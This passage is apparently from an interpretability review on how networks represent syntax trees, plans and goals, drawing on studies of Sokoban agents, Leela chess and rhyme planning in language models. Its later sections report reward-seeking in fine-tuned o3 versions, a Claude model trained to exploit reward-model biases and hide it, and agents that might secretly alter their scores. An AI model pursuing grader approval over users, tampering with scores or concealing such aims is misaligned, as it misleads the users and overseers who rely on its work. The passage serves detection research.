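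They also looked for the tree-shaped computation that best approximates how each model processes a sentence. These trees moved closer to the correct syntax in all the models, including those that failed the tests, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks syntactic structure. The models that generalised best were those that a tree approximated most closely. How closely the tree fits therefore seems to matter more than whether it is correct.

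### Both rules in one network

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found evidence that one transformer can contain both rules. They searched for subsets of its 48 attention heads to switch off, leaving all other weights unchanged. After 15,000 training steps, the complete network gave the tree-based answer on 30% of the sentences where the rules disagreed. With only one subset of heads active, it gave that answer every time. A different subset never produced the tree-based answer on those sentences, but still got every familiar type of sentence right.

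The search found both kinds of subnetwork for most of training, even as the complete network came to favour the tree-based rule. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that only the tree-based rule fits, they could no longer find a subnetwork for word order. The search also failed on networks with random weights, so it couldn't have created the rules itself. But 48 heads have about 280 trillion possible subsets, so the search might have assembled a combination that the complete network never uses as a unit. In models with only one head per layer, the search usually found neither rule, though these models gave the tree-based answer about 70% of the time.

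The training objective helps determine which rule a network learns. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives across five tasks, and only predicting every token, including those in the original sentence, consistently favoured the tree-based rule. They suggest that a grammar with phrases describes whole sentences more simply than word-order rules do, even if the word-order rule is simpler for forming questions.

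The mix of training sentences also matters. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the question examples the same but varied the sentences that the transformer had to copy as a second task. Some had a clause in the middle of another clause, as in "My cat that doesn't bite does purr". Training with these sentences led most models to use the tree-based rule for questions, while all 50 runs without them failed to learn it.

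Training on mixtures of sentence types made the outcome unstable. In some runs, accuracy on the sentences where the rules disagree kept rising and falling throughout training. In others, it settled near either 0% or 100%, and runs that differed only in their random seeds could end at opposite extremes. Accuracy on familiar types of sentence was perfect in every run, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

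The number of distinct syntax trees among the copied sentences had a separate effect. With fewer than 5 trees, models applied the tree-based rule to structures from training but could not extend it to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, it reliably produced the general rule. To support the claim that a model has learned a general rule, a test must therefore include both structures absent from the training data and sentences for which the rules give different answers.

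### When behaviour supports a conclusion about internals

Correct behaviour supports a claim about a network's internals if every plausible way of producing that behaviour would make the claim true. Whatever its attention pattern, a network that always chooses the right closing bracket must have information about the unmatched opening bracket by the time it produces its output. The behaviour doesn't show which layer computes that information or whether attention selects the right bracket directly, because networks that differ in these ways can give the same answers.

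If a network gave consistent tree-based answers on new structures in several tasks, a word-order rule would be an unlikely explanation of its behavior. But part of the network could still implement such a rule, and the tree-based rule might not have its own identifiable mechanism. Partial success is even weaker evidence, because even lazy networks, whose features barely change during training, can beat chance on hierarchical data. Supporting claims about mechanism therefore requires probes and interventions, although a probe can do some of the parsing itself.

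Even a well-supported account of a mechanism may apply only to one stage of training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". At several points in training, they swapped activations between the singular and plural versions to find the components that carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb.

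The model with a billion parameters got 99% of these pairs right after 2,000 training steps and 95% after 143,000. Early on, two attention heads carried the information, but a third head later took over. Many of the same neurons still supplied the information, but to the new head. By the end, 18 neurons and that one head accounted for most of the effect. A correct description of the mechanism at step 2,000 would therefore name the wrong attention heads for the finished model, even though accuracy fell by only four percentage points.

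## What this implies for finding plans and goals inside models

Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord to get a boiler repaired. The tenant decides to describe the fault, cite the lease and set a deadline, then chooses sentences for each part and words for each sentence. In the letter's generative hierarchy, the goal of getting the boiler repaired is near the top, with those three subgoals below it. A language model trained on the letter receives only the words.

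People write and act by breaking goals into subgoals, so goals are latent variables in the data they produce. Networks trained on hierarchical data often represent its latent variables. A network trained on human text should therefore represent goals as high-level latent variables, and the methods that recover hidden symbols from synthetic grammars might help find them.

The second premise is weakest at the top of the tree, where the argument relies on it most. In synthetic grammars, higher symbols usually take more data to learn and improve prediction less, and an optimal predictor can ignore the root. But a person's goal affects choices throughout a long text, so inferring it can improve many of a model's predictions. The argument is a reasonable guide to where to look for goals, but it doesn't guarantee that each one has its own variable.

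This leads to testable predictions. A record of the tenant's goal should persist through the letter, even during a remark about the weather. It should be nearly the same in a polite letter and an angry one. It should also influence later steps, so changing the goal from "get a repair" to "end the lease early" should change which clause the letter cites.

A topic could pass much of this test. The topic "boilers" also persists through the letter and survives a change of tone, and editing it would change later words too. Nor can we tell a topic from a goal by finding that activation autocorrelation grows with depth. A goal differs from a topic because it leads to different actions in different circumstances. For example, a tenant who wants a repair might threaten one landlord and thank another.

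Plans are easier to study than goals. A plan is a represented future step or subgoal that influences present output, so researchers can compare it with what the model does next. Researchers have to test for a goal in many different settings, because a goal is a represented outcome that the model uses to choose among actions across situations.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and nothing in its design explicitly simulates the game.

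Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A linear probe with only 160 weights used a square's numbers to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it never would. The probe did far better than one that used the visible board, and adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped. The network therefore stores each part of the route at the square where the push will happen. The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

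These plans improved with extra computation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately. In some levels, the network seemed to switch from a blocked route to a longer one. This suggests that it evaluates its plans, but the only evidence for this is selected examples.

To test whether the plans guide behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. If g holds a layer's numbers for a square and w is the probe's vector for one of the five answers, the intervention is

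```
g  ←  g + w
```

They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with when they added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
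|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Some random vectors worked much better than others, so the box's route at layer 3 gives the clearest comparison. Because the researchers reapplied the "never" vectors at every step, the experiment is better evidence that the plan guides the agent than that an edited plan persists by itself.

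Evidence of persistence comes from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), whose *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* studied a network of the same design and found a plan representation that predicted actions about 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. They classified 59 as path channels, which represent future movements of the agent or the boxes. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute them from the current board, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels.

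The weights between path channels extend routes one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second direction until the first box has passed.

Although researchers understand this plan in unusual detail, they have not found a variable for the goal of getting boxes onto targets. That goal is the same in every level, so the network doesn't need a variable for it. The goal could instead be built into the weights that extend routes backwards from targets. Similarly, the root of the toy grammar is always S, so a probe has nothing to distinguish. A network might therefore have no variable for a goal that never varied during training.

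### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban agents learned from rewards, so their plans aren't evidence that networks learn goals from the hierarchy in their data. The chess program Leela Chess Zero fits the argument better. Its move-choosing network learned to predict the preferences of a search procedure that examines future moves. Each training example pairs a position with those preferences but leaves out the lines of play that produced them, so those lines are latent variables.

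*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Leela represents these future moves. Leela's network is a transformer that treats each square as a token. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version does not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's second, made after the opponent's reply. A probe that scores pairs of squares predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

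To test for a causal effect, they made a small change to each board that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into a run on the original. At layer 10, copying the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

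One attention head seems to carry information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Deleting that single link, out of the head's 4,096, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

The researchers chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead and did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

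### Does a model choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

Rhyming couplets provide a similar test for language models because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could continue with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and that its activations at the line break already contained components for "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those components, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the intervention changed words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

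*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this kind of planning with improvisation, in which a model writes one word at a time and chooses a rhyme only at the end. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word. For example, a model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might represent "Austin" as soon as it receives "Texas". But it can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so this would probably not be backward planning.

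One study tested planning one word ahead with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". It used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, to find features for the coming noun in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Deleting the noun features reduced correct uses of "an", and multiplying them by five helped when a model had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change made much difference when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common choice.

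With couplets, the same models showed much less planning. Hanna and Ameisen weakened features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened features for another rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhyming without intervention. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the new one, then had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the earlier words in the new line had done little to make the new rhyme more likely.

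Maar and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion after studying 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model toward a new rhyme, they subtracted the average activations for lines with another rhyme from those for lines with the new one, then added the difference at a single token at the end of the first line. To test whether the earlier words of the second line led to its rhyme, they removed its last word and the first line, and let the model complete what remained. The model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. It restored the new rhyme at similar rates when a model had written the line under steering.

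Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model as it completed the line, which could have hidden a small contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed the steering's influence during completion, so their test was better at detecting weak preparation.

The location of the intervention matters too. Steering worked at the last word of the first line in all 23 models, but at the line break it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Changing the model's representation of "sick" to resemble "pain" is almost like changing the input, so it would also affect a model that stores no separate plan and instead attends back to that word when generating the rhyme.

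Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that most of the models they tested look back in this way. Probes at the line break recovered the coming rhyme word in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. When the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a line with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions, but the other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost never did. In those two models, replacing the activations at the rhyme word worked well.

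In most models, therefore, probes can find the future rhyme in a place where changing it doesn't affect what the model writes. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their result for Gemma is evidence of forward planning. Steering results for the same model suggest that the stored rhyme also affects the words before it. These open models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and planning increased with size in the Qwen family, so the negative results may not apply to the newest models.

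### How much of the future is already in the activations?

A rhyme is only one word, whereas the landlord letter would require a model to keep track of several paragraphs. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured planning without choosing a particular word or variable in advance. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes, then calculated how much a code for the model's state before it writes reveals about a code for its later states. The measure is mutual information:

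```
I(A; B)  =  Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) · p(b) ) ]
```

The mutual information between two codes is 0 when they are unrelated. If each code has two equally likely values and they always match, it is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The planning horizon depended on the task. Early activations contained information about more distant tokens when the task required looking further ahead, but mostly about the next token when local syntax governed the task. The activations also contained information about correct continuations that the model did not write.

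The researchers don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. To borrow an example from Hanna and Ameisen, a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 could have highly predictable later states without planning anything.

Plans might be easier to find if a model had to carry all relevant information forward at every token. Ordinary next-token training doesn't require this, because attention can retrieve earlier tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second objective, in which a small network must predict the transformer's next final-layer state from its current one and the next token.

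If both objectives succeed perfectly, each state provably contains everything from the past that helps to predict the rest of the sequence. This is because the current state gives the probabilities for the next token, and the state and that token together give the next state. The next state then gives the probabilities for the token after it, and so on to the end. In experiments, the extra objective also improved performance on planning tasks.

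For the landlord letter, each state would have to contain whatever the remaining text depends on, including any relevant information about the tenant's goal. But the theorem doesn't require a separate variable for the goal, because a state that stored every previous word would also satisfy it.

### Concepts that persist during unrelated output

Better evidence of persistence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Claude models. Its researchers estimated how a small change in a layer's activations affects the model's final layer at the same position and at later ones, averaged over many texts:

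```
J  =  average of  ∂h_final / ∂h_layer
```

Combined with the model's output step, this gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. On average, moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to output the word, immediately or later.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the strongest word direction in several layers was "orange". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones. In both cases, the last few layers switched to the next piece of "crookedly".

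In another experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Replacing the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction changed its answer from soccer to rugby. The researchers also divided the model's vectors for various concepts into a part made from a few word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping the word part between concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

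These concepts persist, don't depend on the sentence the model is writing, and influence what it says later. A model might plausibly keep a goal available in the same way, but "orange" isn't a goal because it doesn't select among actions. The method is limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens. It could miss a goal that has no one-word name or that the model isn't disposed to mention.

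### Whose goal is it?

A model that continues a crime novel has to infer what the murderer wants. An internal record of that goal could meet all the conditions in the landlord example. It would persist between scenes, remain when the text is rewritten in another style, and influence the rest of the plot. Finding such a record would not show that the model itself has the same goal.

A model's own goals may work in the same way as its characters' goals, because an AI assistant's words are also text that the model produces for a speaker. If the model chooses those words by representing the assistant's goals, methods for finding a character's goals could help to find the assistant's. When Claude played another character, the word direction for "fictional" became active, which is consistent with some separation between the assistant and the character it plays. Researchers would still have to determine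 which of the represented goals controls the model's actions.

A model may not act even on a plan for its own next move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied chess puzzles where one of Leela's intermediate layers favoured the correct move but the final output was a different move. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues. Future moves in the winning line were still decodable and influenced the probability of the correct move, so look-ahead had not failed.

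In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Later layers increasingly favoured safe play. Steering the network away from this preference led it to solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Leela has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move Leela chose. Finding a good plan inside a network, along with a favourable estimate of its outcome, is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

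### Aims learned from rewards

A model's aims can come from reinforcement learning as well as from human text. Developers often use it after pretraining to strengthen behaviour that a grader scores highly. The resulting aim might not match any writer's goal, or the one the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

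A language model might similarly learn to seek the grader's approval instead of doing the task as intended. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a summary of the same work, explains that the two aims lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 on synthetic documents that taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning more often did what the grader rewarded. This may be because seeking the grader's approval earns reward in every training environment, whereas a habit suited to one task does not.

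This weakens the argument from data hierarchy, but reinforcement learning usually starts from a model already trained on human text. That text describes students who tailor their answers to an examiner and employees who try to please a manager. Training could let an existing representation of such aims control the assistant's behaviour instead of creating a new one. Researchers trained a Claude model to satisfy the biases of reward models, which score responses during training, and the word directions for "reward" and "bias" became active in it.

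That finding fits the reply, but the researchers deliberately trained the model to behave this way. A goal that emerges during ordinary training may be harder to express in a single word. The Sokoban agents also learned to plan without any human text. The hierarchy in human data can therefore suggest some goals to look for, but not all of them.

### Goals spread over many components

A goal might also be difficult to find because no single component contains it. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of individual attention heads at the line break and found no measurable effect on the rhyme. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to the rhyme word. Replacing the top three together had almost no effect, but replacing the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time, so testing one head at a time would have missed the mechanism. When they changed only the information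 these heads received from the rhyme word, the rate was 57%, about 90% of what replacing the entire activation vector achieved.

Researchers can often still find information that is spread out like this, because many components can contribute to one direction in activation space. For example, the probes for Sokoban plans combined information from several path channels. Searching for variables instead of individual components therefore solves the simpler version of the problem.

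The problem is harder if the model has many separate habits that happen to serve the same aim. A model might please graders in one way when it writes code and in another when it writes essays, just as the network that drew a skull had no shared representation of its symmetry. There is some evidence that planning is fragmented in this way. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen models use different circuits for different planning tasks, and Maar and colleagues found that different attention heads were important for rhyming and for answering questions.

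A model like this would not have a goal in the sense used here, although its habits could still be harmful. Testing in unfamiliar situations can help distinguish the two cases, because a model with a single goal should find new ways to achieve it, while separate habits are more likely to fail or conflict. Editing a shared goal variable should also change behaviour across different tasks.

### A worked example of finding a goal

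Suppose researchers suspect that a coding agent tries to please its grader instead of its user. They may not be able to tell from its written reasoning, because frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down. The researchers find a direction in the agent's activations that seems to represent whom it is trying to please, and they can edit the activations along that direction.

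They test the edit on a simple choice, whether to put comments in the code. First they use synthetic documents to teach the agent what its grader and its user each want. The table gives hypothetical percentages of programs with comments, depending on what the edit changes.

| | Only the grader wants comments | Only the user wants comments | Both want comments | Neither wants comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
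| No edit | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Edit removes a habit of commenting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Edit reverses the belief about the grader | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Edit switches the goal from grader to user | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

In the first situation, all three edits reduce comments from 90% to 10%, so this test alone would reveal little. The second situation distinguishes the habit from the other two explanations. To separate a changed belief from a changed goal, the researchers need situations where the grader and user agree, because reversing the belief about the grader makes a difference there and switching the goal does not.

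The same edit should also change choices that the researchers did not use to find the direction, such as how many tests to write or how much detail to put in an email. If it affects only comments, they have probably found something narrower than a goal. They also need to rule out similar motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. For example, one agent might want the grader's approval, while another wants a high recorded score by any means. If both agents could secretly change their scores in a way the grader would disapprove of, only the second would have a reason to do so.

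The researchers should check that the direction remains active while the agent does unrelated work, such as installing software, and that rewording the instructions doesn't change it much. They should also look at what the agent does before it writes any code. An agent whose goal is to please its grader has a reason to look for the grading instructions first. After the edit, it should spend less effort on that and more on finding out what the user needs. This would resemble backward planning in the rhyme experiments, where the intended ending influences earlier steps.

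The direction might also become active when the agent writes a story about a programmer who flatters an examiner. The direction counts as the agent's own goal only if it controls the agent's choices when there is no such character. Changing only the fictional programmer's aim should leave the agent's own code unchanged. As with other interventions, researchers should keep the edited activations within their natural range and check for other copies of the information if an edit has no effect.

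Before relying on the method, researchers could test it on a model whose goal they already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it does so. The method should find this goal in that model but not in an otherwise similar model without that training. Success wouldn't prove that the method can find goals that arise unintentionally. But if the method misses a planted goal, finding nothing in another model would be little reassurance.
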